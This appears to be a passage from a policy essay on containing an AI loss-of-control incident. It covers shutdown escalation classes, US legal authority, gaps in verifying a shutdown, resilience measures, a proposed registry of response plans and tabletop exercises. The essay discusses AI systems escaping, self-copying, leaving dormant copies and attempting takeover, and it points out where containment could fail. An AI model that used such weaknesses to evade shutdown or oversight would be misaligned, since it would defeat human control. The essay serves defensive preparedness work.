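| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1 | Networks, cloud regions, robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, limits on computing | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power, an international response |
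| 2 | Power and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

The jump from Class 0 to Class 1 is large because an AI system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three. Class 2 would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control for good. As a rule of thumb, he says the damage from the incident should be about as large as the damage from containing it.

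The word "automatic" describes Class 0 much better than Class 1. An emergency shutdown by a regulator needs a regulator with the power to order it, and probably someone on duty to give the order. Gruetzemacher says circuit-breakers can be put into use now with little political difficulty. That is plausible for a switch in one company's data centre, but splitting up a national network would need the cooperation of every large telecoms company and probably a new law.

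He also admits that he has not worked out how responders would tell an accident from an attack. This gap is serious because responders should reset quickly after an accident, but an attacker would want them to do exactly that.

### Authority, channels, law and staff

The next table applies these steps to the United States. Nobody has tried most of the steps, so the table relies on inference from existing law and the earlier cases.

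| Step | Who could authorise it | Channel | Legal basis | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an AI emergency | No clear lead agency | A developer's report to an official | No agreed threshold | People who can judge the report |
| Isolate a model in its developer's data centre | The developer | Internal phones and messages | Ownership | Engineers on call |
| Shut down a copy on rented machines | The cloud provider, or a judge if it refuses | A phone call or a court order | The provider's contract, or general law | The provider's engineers, perhaps government lawyers |
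| Shut down networks | The president | Orders to each network company | Wartime powers over communications | Engineers at every company |
| Cut the power | The president and the energy secretary | Orders to grid operators | Doubtful | Control-room staff and substation crews |
| Verify success and lift the measures | No clear lead agency | Whatever still works | Depends on the original order | Investigators and AI evaluators |

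Beyond the developer's own data centre, the steps increasingly depend on officials, and the legal basis gets weaker as the measures get stronger.

The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. No court has decided whether an AI system could count as a threat of war. The energy secretary can give power companies emergency orders once the president has identified a grid emergency, but these orders are meant to keep the grid reliable, which is nearly the opposite of a deliberate blackout. In an emergency, a president would probably act first and leave the legal argument for later. A power company's lawyers might still delay compliance by asking for the order's legal basis.

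CNAS notes that the White House's AI Action Plan leaves open questions about who has authority to do what. California's proposed shutdown power would settle some of these questions, but only for companies under the state's jurisdiction. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit organisation, reports that an international meeting on AI incidents found that response capacity "exists on paper only" and that enforcement arrangements are largely absent.

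China has settled more clearly who would be in charge. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), it classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and builds its AI response on the existing state emergency system. As in California, however, a flood or an earthquake would occupy the same officials. A national standards committee issued a guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

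Communication channels need as much attention as the law. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, recommends diplomatic back-channels like the "red phones" of the Cold War, along with networks of experts who already know each other. It adds that a line between two governments would not be enough, because private companies control most of the relevant data. A line to each large developer and cloud provider is probably more urgent. Each line should also have a backup, like the radio link that the original Washington-Moscow hotline had in 1963 in case its cable failed.

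International agreement is likely to take longer than any of this. Chatham House therefore suggests giving existing bodies ready-made procedures that they can start without waiting for states to agree. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. These procedures would help share information, but they would not let an international body turn off a data centre.

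### Cutting off the people in charge

Shutting down networks or power also makes it harder for officials to find out whether the shutdown worked, because they can't read a data centre's logs remotely or easily ask its staff what they see. If they decide the danger is over, they still have to get that message to every company that received the original order. Recovery then depends on supply chains that run on the same networks.

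Gruetzemacher explains that lifting the measures too early could undo the containment, because the system may still be running or may have left dormant copies on other devices. But he treats verification as beyond the scope of his paper, and writes that the response should still function if verification works poorly. That seems reasonable for an accident, where responders can reset the system and watch what happens. Against an adversary, poor verification would mean that officials never get the confirmation they need to end the shutdown.

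The delay could be very expensive. Suppose 50 teams have to check 1,000 data centres. With working networks, each team can check ten a day, so the job takes two days. Without them, each team has to travel and needs two days per site, so the job takes 40 days. If the shutdown costs $50 billion a day, the total rises from $100 billion to $2 trillion, not counting the extra harm as food and fuel run out.

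This also complicates Gruetzemacher's rule that the damage from an incident should be about as large as the damage from containing it. The damage from containment depends on how long verification takes, and containment slows verification. In this example, an official who assumed a two-day shutdown would underestimate the damage from it by a factor of 20 and might order it far too readily.

Gruetzemacher offers some partial solutions. Officials could restore power while keeping the networks off, which would let hospitals work and inspectors examine machines on site. Computers could restart in a "safe mode" that allows only diagnosis until someone has cleared them. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence, though he doubts anyone would do it unless the damage was already close to existential. Restoring power first seems the most useful of these, because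 a deliberate blackout could cut off officials' phones before it stopped data centres with diesel generators.

Gruetzemacher also raises the possibility, in a footnote, that protocols may need to make a Class 2 shutdown the default when nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. Fukushima's missing delegation order supports having some kind of default, because an authority can't act if its orders don't get through. But losing contact is very weak evidence of an AI emergency. If a region has a severe blackout every 20 years and an AI emergency that justifies cutting the power every 1,000 years, treating lost contact as a trigger would cause about 50 false alarms for every real emergency. The default makes sense only if officials have confirmed an AI emergency before they lose contact. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false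 alarm would be so harmful.

### Making a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher argues that society should prepare to withstand its own containment measures. A leader who expects a shutdown to kill many people will hesitate to order it, perhaps until it is too late. Stores of food, more secure supplies of medicine and backup power would reduce the harm and make the leader more likely to act when necessary. He would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

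He also hopes that this would deter an AI system from trying to take control, since the threat of a shutdown would be more believable. That is speculative, because it assumes that the system would weigh its chances and decide not to try.

The main argument is stronger, partly because the preparations would be useful even if no AI system ever escaped. A hospital with two weeks of fuel and medicine, for example, is also better off in an ordinary blackout. Gruetzemacher calls such measures politically tractable, and they are less controversial than a pause in AI development. But even measures that nobody opposes can go unfunded for decades if nobody considers them urgent. Gruetzemacher notes that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe, and he is sceptical of governments' plans for continuing to function after one.

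A shutdown that does less harm is also easier to misuse. Several governments have cut off the internet during protests, and a well-rehearsed plan for a national shutdown would make that easier. Any law that creates the power to order a shutdown should therefore include a time limit and court review, although the court would need a way to work while the networks were off.

Gruetzemacher wants a second kind of resilience, which would keep it possible to regain control. Every large power plant could keep a physical shutoff that no software could override. Robots could need a regular permission signal from equipment under human control to keep working. This is safe in that a robot stops if the signal fails, but an ordinary network outage would also stop the robots, including any that a hospital or a farm relied on.

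His priorities for surviving a shutdown are food, medicine and power. Communications for the few people who verify and lift the measures should probably be on the list too, because any time this saves them shortens the shutdown for everyone else.

### Mengesha's registry of responses

Mengesha examines developers' safety policies, which set out what a company will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, usually adding safeguards or delaying the release. They don't cover what the company, its cloud provider and the government would do together if the safeguards failed. For example, he argues that no existing policy has a clear trigger or response for a model that copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself further.

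That is why he complains that these policies assume prevention will succeed. He doubts that even 99% reliability would be enough. If safeguards independently stop each dangerous event 99% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 events gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Mengesha attributes the neglect to economic incentives. A company that prepares for failure pays for the preparation, while the benefits go to everyone, including its competitors. He also cites laboratory games about climate change, in which players stopped cooperating when they didn't know how much warming would cause a catastrophe. They lost confidence that the others would contribute, so they contributed less.

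He proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for responding to them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and suggest changes. Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation or access to public computing, and a company that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit a bond. A minimal version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

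The registry should reduce uncertainty about what others will do, but the climate games only partly support it. Players in those games were unsure where the danger began, and a company would still be unsure of that after reading everyone else's plan.

### Would the registry survive a disruption?

Mengesha lists several ways the registry could fail: the scenarios might be wrong, companies might file plans they can't carry out, people might mistake a filed plan for real preparation, and the panel might fall under the influence of companies or bureaucrats. He does not list the loss of the registry itself in a disruption, so what follows is inference.

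An outage would do less harm if everyone had read the plans beforehand. If a cloud provider had agreed in advance to switch off a copied model at the developer's request, the earlier chain of five steps would shrink to three, because no agency would have to take up the report or issue an order. If each step works 70% of the time during a shock, the three-step chain works with probability 0.7³, or 0.34, compared with 0.17 for the full chain. The provider could act even while the registry and the agency were both offline, as long as the law protected it from being sued over a false alarm.

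This works only if the participants know the relevant parts of each other's plans. Mengesha suggests that access to the filings may have to be restricted, which is sensible because anyone who stole them would learn how every major organisation planned to respond. But if only the public authority held the full set, a ransomware attack like Pennsylvania's could block access to the only record of how the plans fit together. Each participant should at least have a printed copy of the plans that its own plan depends on.

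A loss of staff would do slower and probably worse damage. Plans go out of date as people change jobs and companies change cloud providers. A reviewing body that had lost a third of its staff, as CISA did, might still accept filings on time but not notice that two companies were each waiting for the other to act. The plans could also share a mistaken assumption. If ten companies all plan to call the same agency, all ten plans in the registry will fail when that agency's phones go down. A simple improvement would be to require each organisation to state in its plan what it will do if it can't reach anyone else.

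### Exercises so far

RAND came closest to testing these problems in a set of exercises that it began in spring 2025, before any of the four plans came out. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which current and former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and had spread around the world.

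All four groups doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected machines. They wanted to know which systems to disconnect first and how to work with the companies that ran them, and some players suggested building physical switches into the machines. They also had trouble choosing a response before they knew who was responsible, because they wanted to confront China if it had launched the attack but needed its help if the cause was a rogue AI system. All four wanted a back channel to Beijing that was already in place when the crisis began.

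One group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a separate, trusted way to talk. This was the closest the exercise came to testing a response with services already impaired. But communications were lost only in the scenario, and the players could still talk to each other, with a facilitator to lead the discussion and an expert to brief them. The sessions are also better evidence of what people would worry about than of how a government would perform, since nine of the 12 players in one session were junior analysts.

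European officials ran into some of the same problems. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, so the exercises dealt with misuse rather than loss of control. The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing. They depended on the developer's account of the risk, and international negotiations were too slow. Then a second model appeared with similar abilities and freely available weights, which removed the influence they had over the first one.

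The Institute for Security and Technology also ran two exercises with elements of loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the exercises revealed a gap in knowledge about what such an incident could involve.

No published exercise seems to have tested any of the four plans with services already impaired, though governments may have run some in private. Such a test would not be expensive, because Smith and colleagues already plan to repeat their scenario with better-developed options for the players. In one repeat, the organisers could send a third of the players home, put the rest in separate rooms and cut off the phones halfway through.
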